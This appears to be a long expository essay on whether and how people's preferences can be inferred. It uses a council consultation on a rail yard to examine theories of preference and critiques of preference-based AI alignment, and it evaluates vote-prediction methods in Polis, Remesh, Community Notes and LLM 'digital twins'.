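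Mentalists can read claim 1 literally, to mean that a resident has a ranking before the form arrives, much as she has a blood type, and that the form records it well or badly. But the argument from best theories doesn't show that she has such a ranking. It supports belief in whatever the best theory contains, and if Zaller and Feldman are right, the best theory of survey answers contains a stock of conflicting considerations and a process that samples from them. The considerations would then be real, but her ranking of the three plans might not exist until she read the question. A mentalist can therefore reject the calculability hypothesis and remain a mentalist.

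There is also a dispute about how much mentalism adds to behaviourism. Dietrich and List recognise a preference by the role it plays but leave open whether it is anything more than that role. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that hypotheses about states defined by their roles reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs, all of which a behaviourist could accept.

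### A pattern in the choices

Economists who follow the *revealed preference* approach, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, infer how a person ranks her options from what she chooses. If her choices from every menu are consistent enough, only one ranking fits them. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical version of this approach in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008). They treated two theories that predict the same choices as the same theory.

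Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists have only pots and other remains as evidence, but their theories are about the people who used them. An economist could likewise accept choices as her only evidence and still hold that they are evidence of something other than the choices themselves.

They illustrate the difference with Amartya Sen's story of a polite dinner guest. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, he takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, he takes the small one. No single ranking of the apples fits both choices. One could explain them by ranking each apple together with the situation in which it is offered, or by saying that he follows a rule of politeness. Both explanations fit his choices at the table, but they may lead to different predictions about what he would say if asked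 and what he would do elsewhere. At home he prefers bigger apples, so a program that learned only from his behaviour at parties would buy him smaller apples than he wants.

On the behaviourist account, claims 1 to 3 hold only in a weaker sense. Before a form reaches them, residents are already disposed to answer it in certain ways. Procedure invariance becomes the claim that their responses to different forms match, and where they don't, as with Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets, there is no further fact about which response is the true one. Recovering a preference means predicting a response, which a model could do very accurately. But residents tick boxes and never choose between a park and a housing estate, so their ticks show only that they would rather tick one box than another. To infer which plan residents prefer, the council needs assumptions about what they have in mind, which a strict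 behaviourist has given up.

### The best interpretation of a person

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would move in situations that never arise, and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis uses the case to ask how physical facts could determine mental ones, not to propose a research method. His answer is that a set of beliefs and desires counts as Karl's if it more or less fits the principles by which people ordinarily understand one another.

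Two of David Lewis's six principles for interpreting a person, whom he calls Karl, matter most here. *Rationalization* requires that Karl's desires and beliefs give him good reason to do what he does. *Charity* requires, roughly, that he want what he ought to want, with allowances for his upbringing and evidence. If all the physical facts and the principles together don't settle a question about Karl, it has no determinate answer.

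Suppose a resident has complained about rents for years and volunteers at a homeless shelter, but ticked the park on a sunny afternoon. An interpreter might well attribute to her a preference for housing, even if she has never compared the three plans. Claim 1 can then be true of her without any ranking stored in her head. Her tick on the form has no special authority, because it is one more piece of behaviour to interpret, and a procedure could in principle identify her preference more accurately than her own answer did. Of the three accounts, this is the most favourable to claim 3, but it also requires a great deal of evidence. Lewis's interpreter knows everything physical about Karl and may still find two interpretations equally good, whereas the council's program has only a few votes and a postcode.

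The principle of charity also brings in the interpreter's own values. Lewis admits that what Karl ought to want is only our opinion, and asks whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. His reply is fair in philosophy, but relying on the interpreter's opinion is more worrying when a contractor's model fills in what tenants want and has to use the contractor's idea of what a sensible tenant would want.

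In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later called his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic", because it would be right only if Karl were a unique being. So facts about other people may help determine what Karl wants. This gives some philosophical support for using facts about other residents to learn what one resident wants, but not for assuming that she agrees with them.

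The comparison with a reservoir requires preferences to be standalone facts in a sense that only mentalism supports. For a behaviourist, the program predicts responses, while for an interpretivist, it interprets a person. That interpretation can be clearly wrong even if there isn't exactly one correct one.

### Why a small improvement may not break a tie

A person might lack a preference between two options even after careful reflection. The usual argument for this appears in Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and in the work of the philosopher Ruth Chang. Say that a resident judges the plans by green space and by homes, and gives each plan a score out of ten on both:

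| Plan | Green space | Homes |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 8 | 2 |
| Park with extra trees | 8.5 | 2 |
| Housing | 2 | 8 |
| Sports hall | 3 | 3 |

She can't say that the park is better than the housing or that the housing is better than the park. But she definitely prefers the park with extra trees to the original park. If she held the original park and the housing equal, she would therefore prefer the improved park to the housing. She doesn't, because making the park slightly greener doesn't help her compare green space with homes. So she neither prefers one of the original plans nor holds them equal, which means her preference relation is incomplete.

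Raz takes this pattern as the mark of *incommensurability*. Chang instead calls the two options *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor, who could be improved in small steps until he equals Michelangelo. She argues that no small step could make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. Critics point out that similar reasoning would show that removing one grain at a time never destroys a heap.

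Others doubt that there is a gap. The resident may have a ranking that she hasn't yet discovered, or, as John Broome has argued about such cases, it may be vague which option is better. If she has an undiscovered ranking, there is a fact for a program to estimate, but if the plans are on a par, a number in her blank cell would misrepresent her. She might write "can't decide" on the form in either case.

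*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls such cases *preferential gaps* and cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete. It also answers the objection that gaps are irrational. Suppose the resident could trade one plan for another. She starts with the improved park and swaps it for the housing, since she doesn't prefer the park. She then swaps the housing for the original park, since she doesn't prefer the housing either, and ends up with something she likes less than what she started with. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses trades of this kind to argue that rational preferences must be complete. But, as Elliott Thornley has pointed out, she can avoid the loss without a complete ranking if she remembers which options she has turned down and never accepts one she ranks below any of them. Having given up the improved park, she would refuse the original.

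### Computing with a set of utility functions

An incomplete preference need not stop a computation. Suppose the resident is confident that green space deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight in her decision, and homes the rest, but can't be more exact. For each weight w in that range, a utility function scores a plan with green-space score g and homes score h:

u(plan) = w × g + (1 − w) × h

At the two ends of her range, the plans score as follows:

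| Plan | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Park with extra trees | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Housing | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Sports hall | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The rule is that she weakly prefers x to y exactly when every function in the set scores x at least as high as y. Checking the two ends is enough here, because the scores change in a straight line between them. At every weight, the park scores higher with the extra trees than without them, and every other plan scores higher than the sports hall. But the park with extra trees scores lower than the housing at one end and higher at the other, so she has no preference between them. If the council asks for her best plan, the program should return both.

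Robert Aumann began this line of work in "Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom" (1962). He showed that, under suitable conditions, a person with incomplete preferences still has a single utility function that scores x above y whenever she prefers x to y. But the function can also score x above y when she doesn't prefer x to y. With w fixed at 0.5, the original park and the housing both score 5 and the improved park scores 5.25, so a program using only this function would report a preference for the improved park over the housing that she doesn't have. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a set of functions can avoid this error. For preferences over gambles that meet the standard conditions apart from completeness, a person weakly prefers x to y if and only if every function in the set gives x at least as high an expected utility as y.

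The set also indicates how large the gap is. With its homes score fixed at 2, the park would need a green-space score above 11 to beat the housing at every weight. The scale stops at ten, so no amount of greenery would settle her choice in the park's favour. If the park scored below 6 for green space, the housing would win at every weight. A sceptic may reply that someone who can't say whether green space deserves half the weight is unlikely to have a range that stops at exactly 0.4. The set does replace one suspiciously precise number with two, but it still seems an improvement, because a modest error in the endpoints would usually leave a wide gap in place.

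Most AI systems that learn from choices use a single utility function. A common model, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If the resident picks at random between the park and the housing, the model treats their utilities as equal and must predict that any improvement to the park will raise its share above half, to 73% if β = 1 and the improvement is worth one unit of utility. Someone with a preferential gap might still choose the park half the time. A form with a single "don't mind" box can't distinguish such a gap from indifference, but a council could look for one by making a small improvement to one plan and asking again.

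### Preferences that adapt to what is available

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asks why a society should try to satisfy people's wants if those wants have adjusted to what people can get. He distinguishes this adjustment, which people don't notice, from deliberately changing what one wants and from learning. Someone who prefers the city after trying both city and country life has learned something, whereas an adapted preference tends to reverse when the options change.

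A tenant whose applications for a larger flat have failed for ten years might tell the council that she would rather have the sports hall. Her preference could be real, the same on every version of the form, and easy to predict, so claims 1 to 3 would all hold. Even a perfect instrument would record this preference, so the worry is about how much weight the council should give it.

But an analyst who replaced the tenant's answer with "housing" because he thought she had adapted would be treating her as a worse judge of her own life than the homeowner next door. He would probably do this most often to people who were already badly off. The philosopher Harriet Baber argues that many people with supposedly adapted preferences are making the best of bad options and would gladly take better ones. The tenant may have reasonably concluded that the new flats would go to somebody else.

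The council can partly avoid this dispute by asking her again, this time with a housing plan that reserves a third of the flats for people on the waiting list. If she now chooses housing, her first answer reflected what she expected to get, and nobody needs to override it. If she still chooses the sports hall, the charge of paternalism fully applies, because the council could discount her answer only by relying on its own view of what is good for her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reaches a similar impasse over AI assistants, which would have to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes in what a person values.

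### The reasons a ranking leaves out

Two residents may both rank the park first, housing second and the sports hall third. One wants somewhere for her children to play, and the other wants as little traffic as possible. If the council turns the park into a walled memorial garden, the first resident may drop it to last place while the second still puts it first. The council could not have predicted this difference from their original rankings, which were identical.

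Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that people value things in different ways, such as by loving, respecting, admiring or using them. Someone who refuses to sell a friendship does so because she thinks friendships are not the kind of thing one prices, rather than because she puts a very high price on this one. A ranking that places the friendship above every sum of money records her choice but not her reason.

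Franz Dietrich and Christian List formalized the relation between reasons and rankings in "Where Do Preferences Come From?" (2013). In their model, each option has properties, and only some of these motivate the person at any time. She has an underlying order over combinations of properties, and she ranks two options by using it to compare the motivating properties each one has.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a resident's underlying order comes from adding points: 3 for the park's greenery, −2 for its noise at night, and 2 for the housing's homes for local people. While she is thinking only about greenery and homes, the park wins by 3 to 2. Once a neighbour mentions the noise, the housing wins by 2 to 1. Her ranking has reversed even though the points are the same. On this model, stable weights could produce the kind of unstable answers seen in framing experiments, and claim 1 could be false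 of her ranking but true of the underlying order.

That order is much harder to recover. Ten properties can occur in 1,024 combinations, so a few ticks on a form are enough to infer very little of it without strong assumptions, such as that points add up. A defender of rankings can reply that a complete ranking of every possible plan, including walled gardens and silent parks, would contain the same information, and in principle this is probably right for many cases. But no council will ever have such a ranking, and the reasons are valuable because they let someone work out a preference about a plan that nobody has yet proposed.

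### Preferences as the target of AI alignment

The same dispute has entered AI alignment because the standard training methods learn from preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns from the comparisons to score new outputs, and training steers the AI system towards high scores. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton use the term *preferentist* for a cluster of four theses, of which they think most approaches assume at least two:

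- human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility function can represent;
- rational agents maximise expected utility;
- an AI system aligned with one person maximises the satisfaction of her preferences;
- an AI system aligned with many people maximises the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences.

They object that people construct preferences from values and reasons, leave some of them incomplete, and change them over time. They still accept preferences as evidence. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually trade quality against cost readily enough for a single score to work. Problems arise when a system applies that score to situations where people wouldn't make the same trade.

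Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that proponents of RLHF misdescribe what it already does. An annotator who decides which of two answers better follows an instruction is applying a standard, much as a dog show judge may award first prize to a breed she would never want to own. So they propose aligning AI systems with norms suited to their roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant for a chatbot or the rules of the road for a self-driving car. A good assistant would respect a user's autonomy in a hard choice and would not pretend to know which option was better. They also propose that the people affected negotiate these norms. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that could reproduce copyrighted stories, but the norm might still give the copyright holders a veto.

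This changes what a system has to compute, but may not make the task easier. People often won't negotiate or won't agree, and the paper suggests that designers could then use the norms that people *would* agree on. But a claim about a hypothetical agreement is at least as hard to check as a claim about how somebody ranks three plans, so a confident designer could easily be wrong.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose aligning both AI systems and institutions with "thick models of value". Manon Revel, who criticised the will matrix with Pénigaud, is a co-author. In philosophy, a *thick* concept such as honesty or beauty both describes and evaluates something, while a *thin* one such as "better" only evaluates. For the rail yard, a thick model might represent a resident's concern that children have somewhere safe to play, and could apply it to a plan she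 has never seen. But its builders would have to decide what counts as safe, which they would not have to do for a plain ranking.

### An audit of 94 papers

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to find out how common the preferentist approach is. They began with four influential papers and collected 576 others, published between 2016 and 2024, that cited them. They kept 94 that treated value alignment as a central concern. Two annotators read each paper and answered a set of questions about it. They judged that:

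- 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values;
- 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values;
- 87% used some form of utility maximisation;
- 91% did not refer to any specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

The selection method explains part of this. One of the four starting papers is called *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and the other three use human preferences to train language models. Research that cites them will tend to use preferences too. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the figure for utility maximisation is unsurprising, because RLHF involves it by design. The percentages describe the research that grew out of RLHF better than they describe the wider literature on aligning AI with values.

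Some of the answers are also much less reliable than others. Annotators agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper based values on preferences or principles, and 75.1% of the time on whether it defined value at all. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as static, so the finding that 53% of papers did so is unreliable. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen rates they list average about 70%. Their figures on human raters are also inconsistent. They write that 29 of the 94 papers gave the size of the rater pool, and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. If those 29 were the remaining 23%, about 126 papers would have had human raters, which is more than the total of 94.

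The examples support the finding about preferences, which holds up better than most. But a paper may not need to define human values if its claims are modest enough. For example, the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained with RLHF, wrote that their procedure aligned it with the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers. Smart and colleagues go too far when they infer that anyone who optimises preferences must believe that values are individual, static and reducible to a single kind. A utility function can represent a ranking that someone reached by weighing five different values, and leaving those values out of the function doesn't imply that they played no part in the ranking.

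### The case for counting preferences anyway

Defenders of preferences can concede most of these criticisms. Residents who disagree about why a park matters can still be counted together if they rank it first, without anyone having to judge their reasons. Their answers are observable, at least when they give them. If the council's summary wrongly lists a resident as supporting the sports hall, she can produce her form to show the error. She would find it much harder to show that the council had misapplied the ideal of a good town. Counting answers also prevents designers who dislike the result from replacing it with their own view of what people should want.

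Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject this restraint. They argue that people's preferences, even coherent ones, often damage their own societies, and that people reward AI systems for agreeing with them even though they say they want accuracy. They would train AI to be competent within fixed constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow for differences in values only within those constraints. They don't trust negotiation to set the constraints either, since people with bad values might negotiate bad norms. The evidence that people reward flattery is a good reason not to let ratings decide questions of fact. It is less useful for the rail yard, where the residents could agree on every fact and still want different things. Kazeev and Phan also defend their constraints as what people want from AI when they reflect, which is a claim about preferences.

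Designers who count preferences still choose the options, the wording and the people they ask, so counting reduces their influence but doesn't remove it. But the case for counting doesn't depend on claim 1. A resident's answer can deserve weight because she gave it, whether she reported a ranking she already had or made up her mind while filling in the form. By the same reasoning, the case is much weaker for answers that nobody gave. When a model fills in a resident's vote, she has no completed form to point to, and what she is recorded as wanting depends partly on the designers' assumptions.

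## Predicting the votes that participants did not cast

Suppose the council replaces its form with an online platform where residents write their own statements about the rail yard and vote on each other's. If 800 residents write one statement each, the will matrix has 640,000 cells. Even a resident who votes on 40 statements fills only 5% of her row.

Votes in real consultations are often sparser than this. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, by Pierre-Antoine Lequeu, Salim Hafid and colleagues, covers 14 consultations on three platforms. In the most complete, a German debate on taxation with only 25 statements, participants cast about 62% of the possible votes. In the sparsest, a consultation on the future of Europe, 54,421 people cast 892,273 votes on 4,366 statements, fewer than four in every thousand possible votes. Community Notes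 ratings are sparser still. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analyses 213 million ratings of 2.3 million notes by 1.07 million raters, or roughly one in every 12,000 possible ratings.

The filled cells aren't a random sample either. Some platforms show everyone the same ranked list of statements, while others, including Polis, choose different statements for different people. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain that a statement is more likely to appear if it is new, if it could build consensus or if a vote on it would help to place the participant among the others. A blank may therefore mean that a resident never saw the statement, that she saw it and had no opinion, or that she left before voting on it. *Sparse Matrix*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, shows every vote in a consultation in Bowling Green,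 Kentucky, and uses the same colour for "pass" and "did not see".

### How Polis groups people with few votes

Polis first replaces each blank with the average of the votes that other people cast on that statement. In the four-person matrix from the start of the report, Ana and Chloe both agree that the yard needs trees, so Ben and Dev each get a 1. The other two statements have one vote on each side, so their blanks become 0:

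| | The yard needs trees | The town is short of homes | Parking must stay free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | (0) | −1 |
| Ben | (1) | 1 | (0) |
| Chloe | 1 | −1 | (0) |
| Dev | (1) | (0) | 1 |

The next step is principal component analysis, the method behind semiometry. It first subtracts each column's average, which turns every filled-in cell into a zero. Ben's filled-in vote for trees therefore doesn't move him on the map, so it is less a prediction about him than a way to keep his blank from mattering. However, somebody who votes very little tends to land near the middle, whatever she thinks, so Polis normally leaves people with fewer than seven votes out of the grouping.

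The analysis places each remaining person at a point on a flat map. A procedure called *k-means clustering* then divides the points into k groups. It starts with k centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until nobody changes group. Polis tries values of k from two to five and keeps the one whose groups are most compact and distinct. According to *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, each update starts from the previous one's axes, so the map can adjust as votes arrive.

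K-means will return two groups even if the town has no camps. The Computational Democracy Project tells users that there is no single right way to detect opinion groups.

### Using the wording of a statement

Averages can't predict votes on a statement that nobody has voted on, so Remesh's approach also uses the statement's words. Andrew Konya, one of the company's founders, and colleagues published a version called STUMP in 2022. A language model first turns each statement into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. STUMP then uses the votes to learn a short list of numbers for each participant and a way to compress every embedding to a list of the same length. To predict a vote, it multiplies the participant's list and the statement's compressed list entry by entry, adds the results to get x, and converts x to a probability, 1/(1 +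 e^−x).

If a resident's list is (2, −1) and the statement about trees compresses to (1, 0.2), then x = 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the predicted chance that she agrees is 86%. A new statement that the site should have more greenery would probably compress to similar numbers, so the program could predict her vote immediately. But "the yard needs trees" and "the yard needs no trees" may also have similar embeddings, because they share a topic and most of their words. In 2026 Carter Blair, Ariel Procaccia and Milind Tambe trained a text model so that distances between statements would follow people's preferences rather than the topic.

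Asking each person about fewer opinions can remove the need to infer votes. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) checks results from Remesh data, which includes inferred votes, against a British exercise in which about 200 people worked in small groups and voted on every opinion in their own group. The paper uses only the groups of five, which gives a complete five-by-five matrix of votes for each group. Participants did not vote on the opinions of the roughly 195 people outside their group.

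### Two measures of agreement across groups

Polis and Remesh both use their matrices to find bridging statements. Polis scores a statement by multiplying its approval rates across groups. Remesh uses the lowest approval rate among groups that the organisers usually specify beforehand, such as Israelis and Palestinians.

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, show how these rules can disagree. Take 70 people in one group and 30 in another, and two statements that each have 60 supporters:

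| Supporters | Approval rates | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 of 70 and 18 of 30 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 of 70 and 30 of 30 | 0.43 and 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Remesh's rule favours the first statement and Polis's favours the second, and a town could reasonably want either result. Remesh's rule uses the minimum, which rewards statements that are equally popular in both groups. Polis's rule uses multiplication, which rewards statements that unite many pairs of people from different groups. The second statement has 30 × 30 = 900 such pairs among its supporters, and the first has 42 × 18 = 756.

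Blair and colleagues also object to relying on a single division into groups. They would test a comment against every division that the other comments create. Each of the other comments divides people into a share w who approve it and a share 1 − w who disapprove. If a share a of the approvers and a share b of the disapprovers approve the comment being tested, its score for that division is 4w(1 − w)ab. They call the average score over all the other comments *pairwise disagreement*, because it is high when the tested comment's supporters disagree with each other about many of the other comments.

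They can estimate this score from the observed votes without predicting the missing ones, and in their experiments the resulting rankings were more robust to missing votes than Polis's. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that the chance of voting on a comment doesn't depend on who the voter is. Polis is designed to choose comments to suit each participant, which violates this assumption, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to it.

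### How Community Notes looks past a majority

X publishes a note on a post if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. To find out who has which point of view, it fits a model that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = m + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- m is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful;
- i_u is how generous rater u is compared with other raters;
- i_n is how helpful note n seems after allowing for the raters' viewpoints and generosity;
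- f_u is the rater's position on a line of viewpoints;
- f_n is the note's position on the same line.

The last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. Nobody labels the sides as left or right. The program codes a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, then searches for the values that minimise the squared errors on the ratings people gave. This method, called *matrix factorisation*, summarises a huge table with a few numbers for each row and column. Film and shopping sites use it to recommend items on the customer's side of zero, whereas Community Notes uses it to find notes whose appeal doesn't depend on the rater's side.

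The program also adds a penalty for large values, 0.15 times the square of each i and 0.03 times the square of each f. As *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) points out, the penalty on the i terms is five times as heavy. If only one camp likes a note, the program can usually keep the penalty smallest by attributing those ratings to a shared viewpoint, so i_n rises substantially only when people on both sides like the note. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the algorithm under the system's original name, justifies the heavy penalty by the harm that publishing a bad note would do, which the designers considered worse than missing some good ones.

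To illustrate the effect, suppose that m = 0.2 and i_u = 0 for everyone, and that f_u = 1 for one camp and f_u = −1 for the other.

| | i_n | f_n | Predicted rating, camp at +1 | Predicted rating, camp at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Note B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The model is linear, so its predictions can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If 80% of raters are in the first camp, the average predicted rating is 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.78 for note A and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 for note B. A has the higher average whenever the first camp makes up more than about 64% of the raters. But the rule ranks notes by i_n alone, so it places B above A whatever the size of the camps.

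Ranking by the average gives each rater equal weight, while ranking by i_n treats support from both sides of the divide as more representative than a larger number of supporters. There is a good case for using i_n when the question is whether a fact-check looks fair. In the rail yard decision, somebody has to lose, and 80% of the town might fairly ask why the other 20% should have so much influence. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applies the same model to statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, with "agree" in place of "helpful". The organisers there also wanted common ground rather than a majority.

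Neither invented note would appear on X in practice. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the core model's publication threshold as i_n ≥ 0.40. The deployed system adds further models and filters, and A would also fail one that requires f_n to be between −0.5 and 0.5.

### A second line of disagreement

The core model gives each rater one position on one line. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by hiding 2% of the ratings and predicting them with versions of the model that had different numbers of lines. On the scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no line, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The first line seems to separate left from right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, mainly because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest along it. That interpretation is plausible,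 but they did not measure trust directly.

Andreou and Sirivianos's next test bears on whether anything stable lies behind the ratings. They estimated each rater's two positions from eight other topics and then predicted the same person's ratings of notes on COVID and Ukraine. The second position alone reduced the error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, and shuffling it among raters removed the benefit. This should not work if people made up each rating on the spot with no settled outlook. The result gives claim 1 some support, though a general leaning is what carries over between topics, like the averaged positions that Ansolabehere and colleagues recovered from surveys. The council could not learn from this leaning which plan a resident prefers.

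In another check, they shuffled the rating values, which destroyed any real pattern, and fitted two lines to the result. The two lines still shared the variation equally, as though both were important. They looked worthless only when the model had to predict ratings left out of the fitting. A map of opinion with two tidy clusters may likewise reflect the method used to draw it.

The second line matters for which notes X publishes. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also divided people least on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the second line to the model would not get the more divisive notes published, because their i_n is low with or without it. X would first have to decide whether a note should bridge both divisions or just one.

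### Why accurate predictions can give the wrong total

Suppose 52 of 100 residents support the park, and two programs each predict 90 of the 100 votes correctly. The first wrongly marks ten supporters as opponents, so it reports 42 in favour and the park loses its majority. The second makes five mistakes in each direction and reports 52.

If a program misses M supporters and wrongly counts W other people as supporters, its reported total is off by W − M, while its accuracy depends on W + M. At 90% accuracy, the reported support in this town could be anywhere from 42 to 62. A program can also report the right total for the town but the wrong totals for groups within it. This would happen if the five supporters whom the second program missed were all tenants and the five people it wrongly added were all homeowners.

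Making individual predictions as accurate as possible can make the total less accurate. Suppose a program's only information about 100 silent residents is that 60% of people like them support the park. Its most accurate prediction for each resident is "support", which would be right for about 60 of them, but the total would show unanimous support. Drawing each vote at random with a 60% chance of support would give a total close to 60, but only about 52 of the predictions would be right (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). Adding up the probabilities without turning them into votes would also avoid the exaggeration, but it would not give the council a list of who wanted what.

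### A test on 14 consultations

Lequeu and colleagues measured how much this matters using real data from seven Polis consultations, three from Remesh and four new ones from the platform Make, which together had 89,497 participants and about 1.2 million votes. They hid 15% of the votes for testing and kept another 15% for tuning the models. They compared methods that copy from people with similar voting records, methods that copy a participant's vote on the most similar statement, factor models including STUMP, and a neural network that treats votes as links between people and statements. On three smaller datasets, they also gave a language model each participant's known votes and had it predict the missing ones. This was too slow for the consultation on Europe, which would have needed about 250 million predictions.

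Alongside accuracy, they measured three properties of the completed matrix:

- how often a statement's approval rate stayed within the 95% confidence interval implied by the observed votes;
- how far approval moved in the worst-affected group, averaged over statements;
- how well the groups of like-minded voters survived.

Accuracy was the average of a model's success rates on actual supporters and on actual opponents, so a model couldn't score well by always predicting the more common vote. The neural network ranked first on accuracy but fifth on both approval rates and the survival of groups, and sixth on the worst-affected group. Across all models and datasets, accuracy explained 5% of the variation in results on approval rates, 14% in the survival of groups and 13% in the distortion of political groups. STUMP offered the best compromise, with slightly lower accuracy than the network and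 much less distortion.

None of the methods did well. No model kept 95% of approval rates within their intervals on any dataset. In the best model, the approval rate of the worst-affected group moved by an average of 21.7 percentage points. The best average score for preserving the groups of voters was 22.9, on a scale where 100 means the groups were unchanged and 0 means they overlapped no more than they would by chance. Giving the models more votes per participant improved accuracy and reduced the distortion within groups, but it barely changed the other two measures.

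Some of these figures may understate how well the models perform. The confidence intervals treat the observed votes as a random sample, but platforms choose what to show and people choose what to answer. A model that correctly adjusted for this could fall outside the interval and score worse. If a group has only four hidden votes on a statement, a single error moves its approval by 25 percentage points. The groups found in the sparse matrix might also have been unstable already, in which case losing them matters little. Even with these caveats, a platform could not rely on accuracy alone, because the ranking of the methods would still depend on the measure used.

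Whatever measure they choose, researchers can test predictions only against votes that people cast and the researchers then hid. Those votes all came from people who had seen a statement and decided to vote on it, whereas a platform wants to fill in the votes of people who never saw the statement or had nothing to say about it.

### Digital twins in Brazil

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested language models for this purpose before anyone was measuring collective structure in this way. In *augmented democracy*, citizens would each have a software agent that could express their preferences on individual policies, instead of choosing between whole party programmes. The paper used data from Brazucracia, a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election and asked volunteers to choose between pairs of policies from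 the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The data covered 267 people, 67 policies and 8,719 choices.

The experimenters trained language models on the choices of half the participants, describing each person by characteristics such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning, and then asked the models to predict the choices of the other half. The best of the six models, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models were more accurate than simply assuming that left-wing participants always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two policies of the same candidate, for which that assumption gives no prediction.

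More strikingly, predicted choices also improved estimates of the whole group's results. The experimenters calculated each policy's *win rate*, the share of its pairings that it won, and compared the win rates from a small sample with those from all 267 people. A 5% sample, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in the full results. When a model trained on those 13 people added predicted choices for a fifth of the others, the figure rose to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points.

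That is a large improvement for very little data, but the measure does not penalize exaggerated differences between policies. A model that reported win rates of 20%, 50% and 80% when the true ones were 40%, 50% and 60% would get a perfect score, because the two sets of rates still rise and fall together. The population is also the 267 volunteers, not Brazil as a whole. In this version, a participant's "twin" is based only on her demographic profile, so two people with the same profile would have the same twin. The results improved further when the experimenters also let GPT-3.5 Turbo learn from some of the participant's own choices.

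All the models were more accurate for liberal participants than for conservatives, and for graduates than for people without a degree. Gudiño and colleagues also found order effects in models, like the ones in people that made claim 2 doubtful. Reversing the order of two policies could change a model's answer, with consistency sometimes below 70%.

The accuracy figures are out of date because the models are several generations old. Later work has moved from demographic profiles towards participants' own votes. In the language-model test by Lequeu and colleagues, which took this approach, no method was best on every measure. Researchers have also begun to use models to simulate respondents who do not exist, which raises different problems because no real person can confirm the answers.

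### Separating what people want from how they reason

Even a perfect prediction of every vote would not reveal what people want if their votes contain mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a strong version of this in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which represents how she turns wants into behaviour, including all her biases. Her behaviour is p(R). An observer sees the behaviour and has to infer both p and R from it.

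Any behaviour is compatible with any R, because the planner could ignore R altogether. Take a resident who ticks whichever plan the form lists first. Each of these descriptions fits everything she does:

| What she wants | How she reasons |
|---|---|
| To tick the first plan | Perfectly |
| To avoid ticking the first plan | As badly as possible |
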